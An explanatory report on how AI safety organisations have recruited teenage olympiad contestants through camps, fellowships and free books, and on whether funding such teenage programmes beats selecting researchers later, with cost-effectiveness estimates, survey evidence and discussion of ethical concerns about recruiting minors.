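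## How have AI safety groups recruited from olympiads, and with what results?

Since 2012, AI safety groups have tried to reach olympiad contestants through summer camps, scholarships and free books. Some of the people they reached now work in the field. But no programme seems to have published a full record of what its alumni went on to do, or compared them with similar teenagers it turned away. The evidence consists of anecdotes, partial counts and two surveys by a major funder.

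### The 2012 plan

In June 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then known as the Singularity Institute, published *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. It wanted a small team to work out how to build an advanced AI that would reliably benefit people, and it expected this to take a lot of new mathematics. Members would need to be "probably at the IMO medal-winning level". They would also need to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and committed enough to reducing AI risk to turn down any offer from a hedge fund.

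The institute admitted that almost nobody might meet all these criteria. Since it thought mathematical ability was the hardest to change, it planned to start with able mathematicians and develop the other traits in them. It would teach them about rationality and AI risk, concentrate on the few who became committed, pick the most altruistic and determined of those, and give them a three-month trial. The IMO had roughly 275 medallists a year at the time. If one in five had passed each of three later stages (an illustrative rate), about two a year would have remained.

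The companion post *Reaching young math/compsci talent* says the institute wanted young people because it considered them more open to radical ideas, less tied to a career, and better at inventing new mathematics. Commenters questioned the last claim. One cited a 1988 review in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties, then recalled earlier citing studies that put scientists' peak in middle age.

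Readers also asked why the institute cared so much about the olympiad. One commenter, a chemistry medallist, pointed out that the IMO produces fewer than 500 candidates a year and misses everyone who never entered. The commenter said that their own medal had taken little serious skill and that two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money". They suggested a much wider filter, such as the top 1% on a university entrance test.

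The institute replied that it meant people as able as a medallist, whether or not they had a medal. It asked for a better predictor of raw ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a contest for North American undergraduates) or a perfect maths SAT score at an early age. Someone proposed original research, but others answered that few teenagers get the chance to do any.

The best defence of recruiting from olympiads came from an IMO medallist who had helped choose students for the institute's summer camp. The commenter wrote that contests miss most people of comparable ability but produce far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. The later studies of medallists found roughly the same combination of low coverage and a high hit rate.

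Other commenters worried more about what the plan left out. One asked who would catch the philosophical mistakes of a team with one philosopher and several mathematicians. The same commenter thought a highly rational person would be fairly unsure that AI risk was the best thing to work on, so searching for deeply committed people might exclude the most careful thinkers.

The institute doesn't seem to have published how many people went through these stages. The most lasting result of its interest in contestants was the summer camp.

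### SPARC

The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free American camp for secondary-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. In 2012 it was due to last eight days and cost roughly $30,000. The organisers relied heavily on contest results to choose students, and filled the places for top talent by sending invitations to people they wanted. According to the institute, SPARC would have no classes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but would draw gifted teenagers towards "efficient altruism", now known as effective altruism, which means finding out what helps others most and doing it.

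AI later became much more prominent. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition* (2023) lists an $88,050 grant for the camp, made several years before the web page, with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford University as the lead investigator. The proposal gave IMO competitors as an example of its intended students. It included many classes on AI and related technical subjects, two on AI's effects on society, and career guidance with AI safety research as "a primary consideration".

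Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, paid for most of the expansion. It gave SPARC $304,000 for 2016 and 2017. The program then lasted two weeks, and many of its students had been among the highest American scorers in national or international mathematics contests. In 2018 the foundation renewed its support with $560,000 over two years and said it was especially interested in whether SPARC made students more aware of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality SPARC 2022* (2022) reports another grant of $700,000 over two years. In August 2024 the foundation recommended a final $180,000, which Good Ventures' *SPARC* (2024) calls an "exit grant".

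These four grants come to about $1.74 million. The yearly amount rose from about $150,000 in 2016–2017 to $350,000 after 2022.

There is much less information about what the money achieved. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* says that "a decent number" of former students of SPARC and its European counterpart went on to work directly on the causes that effective altruists consider most important, which include global poverty and pandemics as well as AI. The post gives neither the number who did so nor the total number of former students.

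SPARC can also help students who don't become safety researchers. Chen, who became an olympiad coach, writes in *Things SPARC* that he attended in 2013 and 2014 and learned there about a quarter of the life skills he regularly uses. If SPARC were judged only by how many alumni work in AI safety, he would count as a failure despite the benefit he describes.

The teenagers SPARC chose were also likely to succeed anyway, so even a full count of alumni in AI safety wouldn't show how much difference the camp made. SPARC's first students are now about 30, old enough for a follow-up study to show how many went into research. To estimate the camp's effect, such a study would also need to trace applicants who narrowly missed a place.

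### The European camps

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Singularity Institute spin-off that helped run SPARC, brought the idea to Europe. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* includes $120,000 for EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot for mathematically gifted secondary-school students. The foundation noted that CFAR was particularly interested in increasing the number of people who could work on AI risk.

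The pilot grew into the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a two-week workshop for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* describes a grant of $340,000 over two years. If the grant covered all costs, ESPR spent about $4,250 per student. Longterm Wiki's *European Summer Program on Rationality* reports a further $510,000 over two years, granted after ESPR separated from CFAR. Open Philanthropy later gave ESPR $4,715,000, partly for a residency programme for alumni in London. By then ESPR ran several summer programmes for students up to the age of 20.

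Organisers preferred selective camps partly because broader outreach had disappointed them. *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* predicts lacklustre results from general talks to school pupils, whereas SPARC and ESPR look for students who have done well in science olympiads. Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC) ran workshops in North American schools but suspended them after missing its main target. Its staff thought more targeted groups might have worked better, but they also blamed their own reliance on email and teenagers' crowded schedules, so this isn't a clean comparison between selective and open programmes.

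### Atlas

The Atlas Fellowship was the most expensive attempt. At its launch in 2022, its founders announced a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme for about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world. Its backers were Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Olympiad medals were one of several ways to qualify for the Atlas Fellowship. According to its *November 2023 Update* (2023), the organisers looked for intellectual ability, initiative, curiosity and a willingness to change one's mind. Applicants could also show ability through original research, a passion project or an SAT score of 1500 out of 1600, a far lower bar than a medal. They did written exercises and interviews. In 2022 Atlas took 111 fellows from 18 countries to an 11-day programme in California.

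A former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected criticised its spending in the forum post *Atlas Fellowship*, asking why a hundred teenagers needed $50,000 each. The prizes and a project fund came to $6.74 million before teaching and travel costs, and the critic estimated the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow. SPARC and ESPR already attracted able students without scholarships. Atlas also claimed to be searching for new talent, but the critic suspected that it found many of its fellows through olympiad communities.

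One commenter defended the Atlas scholarship as a way to free young people to do early research instead of ordinary paid work. Another pointed out that Atlas restricted the money to educational expenses, which undercuts that defence.

The known grants allow a rough check on the critic's estimate. EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* records $5 million from each of the two backers by July 2022. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million, and Longterm Wiki's *Atlas Fellowship* lists another $2 million from April 2023. The total is $13.8 million for 111 fellows in 2022 and up to 100 in 2023, or about $65,000 each. FTX collapsed in November 2022, so some of its $5 million may never have arrived or may have been returned. Without that $5 million, the figure is about $42,000 each. The second year cost less because Atlas Fellowship cut the scholarship to $10,000.

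Atlas closed in November 2023. In the closing letter, a co-founder gave three reasons: funding for growth was no longer available, the programme had succeeded "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped", and some of the staff thought they could do more good by working on AI safety themselves. The co-founder mentioned an evaluation of the programme's effects but gave no results. Atlas's website quoted a fellow who had helped to draft a proposal for an international agency to verify AI systems. Organisations pick their best stories for their websites, so this is little evidence about the other fellows.

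### Harry Potter for olympiad winners

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, in which Harry applies scientific reasoning to magic. In 2012 MIRI called it one of its best recruiting tools, because a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computer science departments had read it. MIRI planned to print the opening chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in leading departments.

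Russian volunteers later did this on a much larger scale. A crowdfunding campaign paid for about 21,000 copies, each in three hardback volumes. From December 2022, they sent copies to winners of international or Russian olympiads who asked for one. They often included *The Precipice* or *Human Compatible*, two non-fiction books that discuss the dangers of AI. Delivery cost about $5 a copy.

By the organiser's count, the volunteers have contact details for 1,500 of these students and former students, including more than 60 IMO and IOI medallists. The organiser says the only follow-up has been an email about Atlas to some who were still at school. A couple of the recipients became Atlas fellows.

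The organiser asked Russian-speaking safety researchers to go through the list, send the most promising people a short summary of AI risk and offer them a call. The organiser argued that this would be a slightly better use of most researchers' time than the technical work they might otherwise do. One IMO medallist doubted that medallists were such a useful audience and saw no value in sending them the novel. Another supported the plan and said that the novel was part of the reason they had entered AI safety.

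A third critic complained about a separate project from around 2019, which also gave copies of these books to olympiad students. The critic said someone had spent a $28,000 grant on the books and then never contacted the readers. The Russian volunteers said they had used no money from effective altruism funders to print theirs.

The organiser also claims that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety got into it through the novel. Even if that is true, it doesn't show what share of the novel's readers enter the field, which is presumably small. The novel is free online, and some of the winners had read it before they asked for a copy, so the gift can't have introduced those winners to it. The volunteers could test the follow-up plan with little effort by contacting a random half of the 1,500 and checking a few years later whether more of that half had entered the field than of the other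 half.

### Non-Trivial, Leaf and what is running in 2026

Non-Trivial chooses teenagers mainly through its own application rather than contest results. McIntyre's *Non-Trivial Fellowship* announced the first round, an eight-week online programme for people aged 14 to 20 in Britain and the European Union. Participants got $500 to start a research, policy or business project, and the best projects shared up to $30,000. EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* reports more than 25,000 applications in the first year and $1 million in funding from the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy by July 2022.

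The programme has since joined Leaf, which runs online courses for teenagers, under one legal organisation. Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* gives their results for 2026:

| Programme in 2026 | Applicants | Accepted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Trivial research course | 3,823 | 13.9% | 417 |
| Non-Trivial fellowship | not given | 137 people | 125 |
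| Leaf, winter | 3,901 | 11.2% | 320 |
| Leaf, summer | 3,580 | 13.5% | 364 |

The two Non-Trivial programmes cost about $300,000 together, or roughly $550 per completion. That is around a hundredth of what Atlas spent per fellow. Leaf gets some of its income from parents, who pay on a sliding scale, and about 40% of its winter students attended free.

Non-Trivial's applicants solve a set of puzzles. The organisers say the median score of those accepted for the research course was just below the 99.9th percentile for adults. For the first time, they excluded applicants they had caught cheating. Some high scores may still not be genuine, since the test is online.

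Non-Trivial and Leaf have traced the careers of more than 500 recent alumni. More than 40 of them, about 8%, have been staff, organisers or fellows at effective altruism or AI safety organisations, including Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, and MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. This figure covers more than alignment research, since it also counts roles in student groups, biosecurity and charitable giving. The traced alumni may also be more successful, or keener to stay in touch, than the rest. The organisers list olympiad medals among their alumni's achievements too, but many of those students were probably strong contestants before they joined.

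None of these figures measures how much difference the programmes made. A teenager who applies to a programme about the world's most pressing problems is probably already interested in them. Non-Trivial could estimate its effect better by tracking applicants just above and just below its admissions cutoff, since it turned away about 3,300 people from this year's research course alone.

Leaf and Non-Trivial are still running. Leaf's next course begins on 12 October 2026, and Non-Trivial opens applications for its winter course in October. They have a new main funder, Carina Initiatives, and plan to reach 1,600 students in their main programmes over the next year. Atlas and SHIC's workshops have ended. It is unclear whether SPARC and ESPR ran in 2026.

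### How people say they entered the field

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy asked 217 people what had brought them to work meant to benefit the long-term future, which includes reducing the risks from AI. All of them were doing or considering such work, and Open Philanthropy or its advisers expected most of them to have especially valuable careers.

According to Open Philanthropy, the median respondent first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, and 27% were 18 or younger. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that 9% were 16 or younger, about 18 of the roughly 195 people who answered. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age for them to hear about these ideas. University groups had much more influence than other local groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for about half of the influence that respondents credited to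 groups of any kind.

The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023. A member of its staff published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which argues for more programmes that bring people into the field. The 329 respondents named the four biggest influences on their careers, without a list to choose from:

| Influence | People who named it |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
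| 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation | 66 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| ESPR | 7 |
| Atlas | 6 |
| MATS | 6 |

SPARC isn't on the published list of influences, which goes down to those with five mentions. At most 13 people, or 4% of respondents, named ESPR or Atlas.

These numbers don't show that teenage programmes work badly, because ESPR had reached perhaps a few hundred students by 2023, while university groups had reached many thousands. If the totals were, hypothetically, 300 and 20,000, then about 2.3% of ESPR's students and 0.4% of the university groups' members would have answered the survey and named the programme, so ESPR would look more effective per person. The survey doesn't give the real totals.

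Some of the people who named a youth programme may have taught at it. The same article tells the stories of eight people whose work its author considers valuable. Only one story mentions Atlas, and it is about a man who taught there and met a colleague who later hired him to make videos. The other stories are mainly about university experiences, such as getting a book from a stranger in the first week, joining a reading group, or attending a workshop that led to an internship. Most of Atlas's 2022 fellows had just left school at the time of the survey, so few of them could have had careers to report.

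Both surveys also leave out nearly everyone who attended a programme and chose another career. Rose acknowledges this limit for the 2020 survey, which he describes as mainly about success stories. People who were put off by hearing about AI risk at 16 would rarely be among the respondents, so the preference for hearing about it at that age comes from people who were persuaded. The surveys also cannot show what respondents would have done without the influences they named. Someone who credits a university group, for example, might have found the same ideas online a year later.

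The foundation has an interest in the answers too, since it used the surveys to evaluate its own grants. In 2023, 60% of respondents named something it funded as one of their top four influences. But the foundation had chosen many of the respondents, and it already knew people through the programmes it funded.

A newer argument is that recruits who start now may arrive too late. In a discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter guessed that about half the people who begin studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Someone replied that people in the field do much of their good outside research, and that the most capable recruits will use AI to improve their own work.

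### Recruiting minors

The institute's reasons for recruiting young people in 2012 are also reasons to be careful. If teenagers are more open to radical ideas, a confident adult can more easily persuade them of a wrong one. They have also had less time to find out what other careers are like.

Some of the early plans gave grounds for this concern. The institute wanted to build a database of conversations to have with "strategically important" young people, and to have another person ready to talk to anyone who showed interest. It also planned to send copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays, to lists of bright students. One commenter warned that this would look like spam. Another compared it to receiving a religious text, but thought it less creepy because the book's contributors disagree with one another.

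SPARC responded in 2012 by leaving existential risk out of its classes. That response became weaker once the camp's organisers asked for money to present AI safety as a leading career option and its largest funder hoped it would make students aware of effective altruism. Chen writes that on paper SPARC looks like a mathematics or computing camp. Parents who agree to such a camp haven't necessarily agreed to let it try to influence their child's career.

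Atlas was more open about its aims. On its website, it listed global poverty and the risks from advanced AI among the problems it cared about, said the 2023 programme would focus on AI, and named Open Philanthropy as its funder. Classes on AI risk, climate change and ending poverty were optional. The organisers hoped fellows would find important problems they themselves had missed. Someone from the programme replied to the critical post that staff had been discussing how to make argumentative people feel welcome. That would help, because teenagers who all agree with their teachers are less likely to notice the teachers' mistakes.

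A 17-year-old with no savings may find it hard to turn down $50,000, or to criticise the people offering it. The critic of Atlas also asked whether a personal relationship linked a co-founder to the official who assessed the grant. A commenter believed that there was an indirect link and that a different official had since taken over. When a programme houses and pays teenagers, its funder is one of the few outsiders who can check on it, so the funder's independence matters more than usual.

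Students asked the Russian volunteers for books, but a student who gives an address to receive a novel hasn't asked for a phone call about a career. The organiser also talked of "alignment-pilling" the readers, which suggests persuasion more than open discussion. Trading firms and start-ups approach olympiad medallists too, but a medallist who hears from a trading firm knows that it wants to hire them.

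Non-Trivial asks about harm directly, and says that neither its feedback forms nor an anonymous form for its 2026 research course produced any reports of harm related to ideology, course content or relationships. That is reassuring about the course, and an online course carries fewer risks than two weeks away from home. But students filling in a form at the end of a course can't report a career choice that they will regret at 25. The respondents to the 2020 survey were people who had stayed, yet even they were more likely to say that an influence had harmed them if it came from the rationality movement, the background that SPARC and ESPR share.

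## Is recruiting teenagers a better use of money than selecting people later?

Recruiting teenagers is probably not a better use of money at present, because a 16-year-old needs at least five years to become a researcher and AI is changing quickly. A teenage programme could still be the better choice if it is cheap and changes many career decisions, and if AI progress turns out to be slow. Nobody has measured how many decisions these programmes change, so any comparison involves guesswork.

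### A million dollars each

A programme's effect on research is

*added researchers* = *people reached* × *rise in their chance of entering safety work* × *chance that an entrant does good research*.

Suppose one funder spends $1 million on a summer camp for 16-year-old olympiad medallists, and another spends $1 million on a fellowship for graduates who pass a work test, a short task that resembles the job. The camp's cost per student is the rough figure for ESPR, a European camp. The 20% discount, which makes research done next year worth a fifth less than research done now, comes from models used by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The other assumptions are invented.

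| | Camp at 16 | Graduate fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $4,250 | $50,000 |
| People reached | 235 | 20 |
| Rise in chance of entering safety work | 3 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| Chance that an entrant does good research | 20% | 30% |
| Added researchers | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Years until they start | 10 | 1 |
| Value after a 20% yearly discount | 0.15 | 0.96 |

The camp adds slightly more researchers, but the fellowship is worth about six times as much after discounting. If the camp's students skipped the PhD and started research after five years, the camp's value would rise to 0.46, which is still half of the fellowship's.

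The comparison also depends heavily on the cost per student. At about $65,000, roughly what the Atlas Fellowship spent, the camp would reach 15 people and add less than a tenth of a researcher, even before discounting. At Non-Trivial's cost of $550, the same money would reach about 1,800 teenagers. With a ten-year delay, Non-Trivial's course would match the fellowship that selects people later if it raised each teenager's chance of entering safety work by 2.5 percentage points.

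The most uncertain assumption about people is how much a programme raises their chance of entering the field. For a teenage programme, 0.3 and 8 percentage points are both defensible, and they give results that differ by a factor of 27. Olympiad studies provide evidence only about the chance that an entrant does good research, and that evidence is indirect because the studies measured success in mathematics and science. The range for that chance is narrower. IMO gold medallists were about two and a half times as likely to get a maths PhD as contestants without a medal.

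### Whose career did the programme change?

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses BlueDot Impact as an example. BlueDot runs courses on AI safety and has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those who joined about 10% more likely to do so, BlueDot is responsible for nearly 100 careers.

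Averaged over everyone BlueDot reached, that is a rise of about 1.4 percentage points. The 10% is an assumption, and the count of 1,000 also needs checking. 80,000 Hours puts the whole field at just over a thousand full-time people in 2025, so either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course, the field has grown a lot since, or the two counts define a safety job differently.

Programmes for adults have hardly better evidence than those for teenagers. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 of them, including the alignment research fellowship MATS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. All 17 score their applicants and turn most of them away, so they could compare people just above and just below the cutoff. (ML4Good, a programme outside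 the audit, published its own assessment in response and said it would aim to add a comparison group.)

Without such a comparison, good selection can look like a large effect. Thomas-Walters points out that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that keen might well have entered the field anyway. When MATS asked its fellows in winter 2023–24 what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% mentioned alignment research without a mentor and 21% a technology job outside alignment. A programme has more room to influence teenagers, who have made fewer decisions, but they also have more time to change their minds again.

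Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the fellowship mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, not to reach people who would never have entered. In the calculation, at a 20% annual discount, starting a year earlier makes someone's research worth 25% more.

People also disagreed about how much of a programme's benefit comes from the strongest applicants, which matters for recruiting medallists. A commenter who works with ML4Good said that the top three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined, so a study of people near the cutoff would miss most of the benefit. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to get a safety job without help. Both can be right, and the two effects can offset each other. Suppose a medallist who enters the field has a 40% chance of doing good research, and a programme raises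 the chance of entry by 2 points. A less impressive student who enters has a 10% chance, and the programme raises the chance of entry by 8 points. The expected gain is the same for both groups, 0.8 researchers per hundred people.

The formula also assumes that a recruit adds to the field instead of taking a job someone equally good would have done. That may be wrong for junior researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. In 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. A teenager recruited now could become one, but probably not before about 2040. 80,000 Hours counters that the best candidate for a job is often much better than the second best, in which case adding one outstanding person still helps.

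### Do work tests predict better than medals?

Choosing people later gives a recruiter more information, but it predicts performance less well than one might hope. Psychologists test selection methods by correlating applicants' scores with their later job performance. A much-cited 1998 review ranked work samples highest. Sackett and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, and they lower most of the estimated correlations by 0.10 to 0.20.

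The correlations below come from Master HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*. The last column converts the revised correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two random applicants becomes the better worker, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves.

| Method | 1998 review | Revised | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
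| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |

A structured interview asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers the same way. It now ranks first on average, but its results vary more between studies. The published spreads imply that about 80% of structured interviews would have correlations between 0.18 and 0.66, compared with 0.21 to 0.45 for work samples. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up to the 2021 paper, warns against looking only at the averages. One critic thinks the lower figure for cognitive ability depends on too many subjective decisions about method. All these figures describe jobs in general, and research may be harder to predict.

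Evidence from alignment research itself is scarce. The best comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's own admissions, though the analysis has summaries that don't always match its tables. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 got offers. Earlier cohorts took a standard timed programming test, the part of the admissions process most like an informatics olympiad.

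The test was good at predicting who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* then compared fellows' test scores with their mentors' ratings during the programme. The correlations in three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, each based on 57 to 71 people. The pooled correlation is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06.

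So among people MATS had already admitted, those with higher scores on the programming test did not tend to be better researchers. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. That may be sensible, but the result doesn't show that programming skill is useless, because MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected. Fellows admitted with low scores presumably had other strengths, so the lack of correlation may be a selection effect. The test could still be useful for screening out applicants who can't program well enough.

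Using more information helped somewhat. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the test with education, reviewers' scores and other parts of the application, which together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. But a regression on so few fellows can explain a good deal by chance. If the models used about five features in the first cohort and nine in the others, as the description suggests, random numbers would have accounted for about 9%, 14% and 17%.

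Having publications was the most consistent sign of a good fellow, though not a strong one, and few teenagers have any. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* compared MATS's overall application score with an outside take-home engineering test taken by 87 applicants and found no correlation. The applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so the narrow range of scores probably hid some of the link.

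Average mentor ratings at MATS stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it selected people. According to the analysis, the pool of applicants limits quality more than the selection method does. If so, that is a reason to reach more people, perhaps including teenagers. But mentors may judge each cohort by its own standard, which would hide any improvement.

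Experienced researchers find it hard to judge beginners in person, too. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* describes an exercise in which an anonymous senior researcher rated 60 junior people they had met who were interested in AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at first and how promising they seemed now, on a ten-point scale. The average barely changed, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher was guessing at past impressions from memory, so these figures may understate how much the ratings changed.

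A supervised trial project gives more information than a meeting. But Beth Barnes, who ran a team testing AI models for dangerous abilities, writes in the same post that she often felt very uncertain even after long trials. People's results depended on how much attention she had given them and whether they worked in the office. She also cared more about how fast they would improve than about what they could already do. No published study seems to measure how well such trials predict success in alignment research.

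A good research record doesn't determine where someone will work, either. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues used machine learning to try to predict where trainees in medical research later worked. The trainees' application records didn't predict whether they would work somewhere that favoured research. Nor did their publications during the PhD, which were tested in a smaller, more detailed dataset. These trainees had all won places on selective programmes, so range restriction applies here as well.

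The assumed gap between a 30% and a 20% chance of doing good research is therefore about as large as the evidence can support. The main advantage of choosing graduates is that they can start soon.

### How much time is there?

Someone who is 16 in 2026 will finish a first degree around 2031 and a PhD around 2035 or later. A PhD isn't essential, and MATS reports that only 10% of the fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme had one. But even without one, this student is unlikely to do much full-time research before 2031.

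*Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. Our 16-year-old would still be at school or just leaving. The target is a company's goal for its own product, so it isn't neutral evidence about what will happen. But if OpenAI met it, the graduate fellowship would also be too late. Kidd says MATS's most important results usually appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship ends, so a fellow who started in early 2027 might have little to show by then. In that case, the money would do more good helping people who are already researchers.

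The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), expects artificial general intelligence much later, in 2050. The survey defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The date assumes that this happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. Together these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, when today's 16-year-old will be 40. AI could take over much of alignment research well before it met that definition.

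Others expect human-level AI sooner. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the forecasters surveyed expected it by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Epoch compares the group to junior AI professionals, so it may not represent the whole field.

We can turn these dates into discount rates if we assume that human research stops mattering once such AI arrives, and that its chance of arriving is the same every year.

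| View | Yearly discount | Value of camp | Value of fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of human-level AI by 2030 | 16% | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 40% chance by 2050 | 2% | 1.15 | 1.2 |

The fellowship is worth four times as much as the camp under the short forecast. The two are worth about the same under the long one, and small changes to the other assumptions would put either ahead. A funder's view of AI progress therefore matters more to this choice than anything known about medallists.

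The Center for AI Safety gives a different reason for its 20% rate. New research topics often grow exponentially, so early entrants have more influence on where a topic goes. It suggests that if researchers had started studying the internal workings of neural networks a year earlier, that field might now have 20% more people. It thinks even 30% is plausible, which would make research done ten years from now worth 3% of research done today. Some people think the most useful safety work needs more advanced AI systems to study. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, the camp would be worth six times as much as the fellowship.

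### A published model that includes Atlas

The Center for AI Safety has compared several training programmes with a more detailed version of this calculation. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as defending models against inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

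*type* × *ability* × ∫₀⁶⁰ (*research time* × *relevance* × *productivity* × *time discount* × *chance of still working in AI*) d*t*

with the programme and without it, and takes the difference. "Type" gives a professor ten times the weight of a research scientist, and an engineer or PhD student a tenth.

The table shows the published results for four programmes. The costs and benefits per person are estimates from an early stage of the model, in which every participant adds 1.16 research years.

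| Programme | Cost per person | Research years per person | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $80,000 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $6,000 | 0.1 | 19 |
| University student group | $2,300 | 0.3 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $2,100 | 0.7 | 340 |

Atlas comes last by a wide margin because of its cost, not the age of its fellows. Per person, it does slightly better than the student group. A camp that matched Atlas's results per person at ESPR's price would produce about 90 research years per $1 million. That is still less than the student group, but more than the 35 from the model's benchmark of funding an exceptional PhD student for five years.

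The delay also lowers Atlas's result. The final adjustments, for productivity, people leaving the field and time, divide it by about 70, compared with about 20 for the student group, which includes some people already doing PhDs.

The people who built the model call most of its inputs first guesses made after "a short moment of thought". They couldn't discuss the Atlas figures with its organisers, so they leaned towards optimistic estimates for it. They also say a programme's result could differ a thousandfold between two reasonable views of which research topics matter. The centre ran the undergraduate course itself, though that course did badly in the comparison.

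One reader asked where the estimates of participants' ability came from and which inputs were based on data rather than the centre's opinions. Another looked in the published code for the benchmark researchers' tenfold ability and found every ability setting equal to one. The model also assigns no value to policy work, and its results for established researchers are hard to believe. For example, in the model, a $5,200 social event at a machine-learning conference produces 150 research years.

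Simpler measures avoid some of these guesses by leaving factors out. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, judged a group of career programmes by how many moves into high-impact work they could bring about for their cost. This measure doesn't account for the quality or timing of the resulting work. Such estimates can also count the same benefit more than once. If a camp, a university group and a fellowship are each credited with one researcher's whole career, all three look better value than they are.

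### Recruits who make AI more capable

A student who learns about advanced AI at a safety camp may decide to build it. Two of the three OpenAI founders with olympiad backgrounds later led work on its best-known models. John Schulman was on the American physics team in 2005 and led the team that created ChatGPT, according to *John Schulman* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Wojciech Zaremba won IMO silver for Poland in 2007 and later led work on OpenAI's GPT models, according to *Wojciech Zaremba* on the same wiki.

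Adult programmes may carry this risk too. A commenter on a MATS report suggested that the programme's choice of mentors and fellows might produce a group unusually keen to join the companies building the largest models. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some critics think the safety field has already sped up AI progress by drawing attention to AI's economic potential.

The usual reply is that these people might have joined AI companies anyway. The companies pay extremely well and offer hard technical problems, and a gifted programmer can hear about them without attending a summer camp. The OpenAI founders' contest records don't show that any safety programme influenced them. If a medallist would otherwise have built more capable systems, persuading them to work on safety could add a safety researcher and leave the company with a slightly weaker hire.

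As with safety work, the programme should be judged by how much it changes students' chance of entering capabilities work. Suppose the camp raises their chance of entering safety work by 3 percentage points and their chance of working to make AI more capable by 1 point. Assuming both groups are equally able, the camp does net harm only if the average capabilities researcher does more than three times as much harm as the average safety researcher does good. People in the field disagree about that ratio, and some would count faster AI progress as a benefit.

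No programme for teenagers has published figures for both effects. A follow-up study would have to record what alumni work on as well as where they work.
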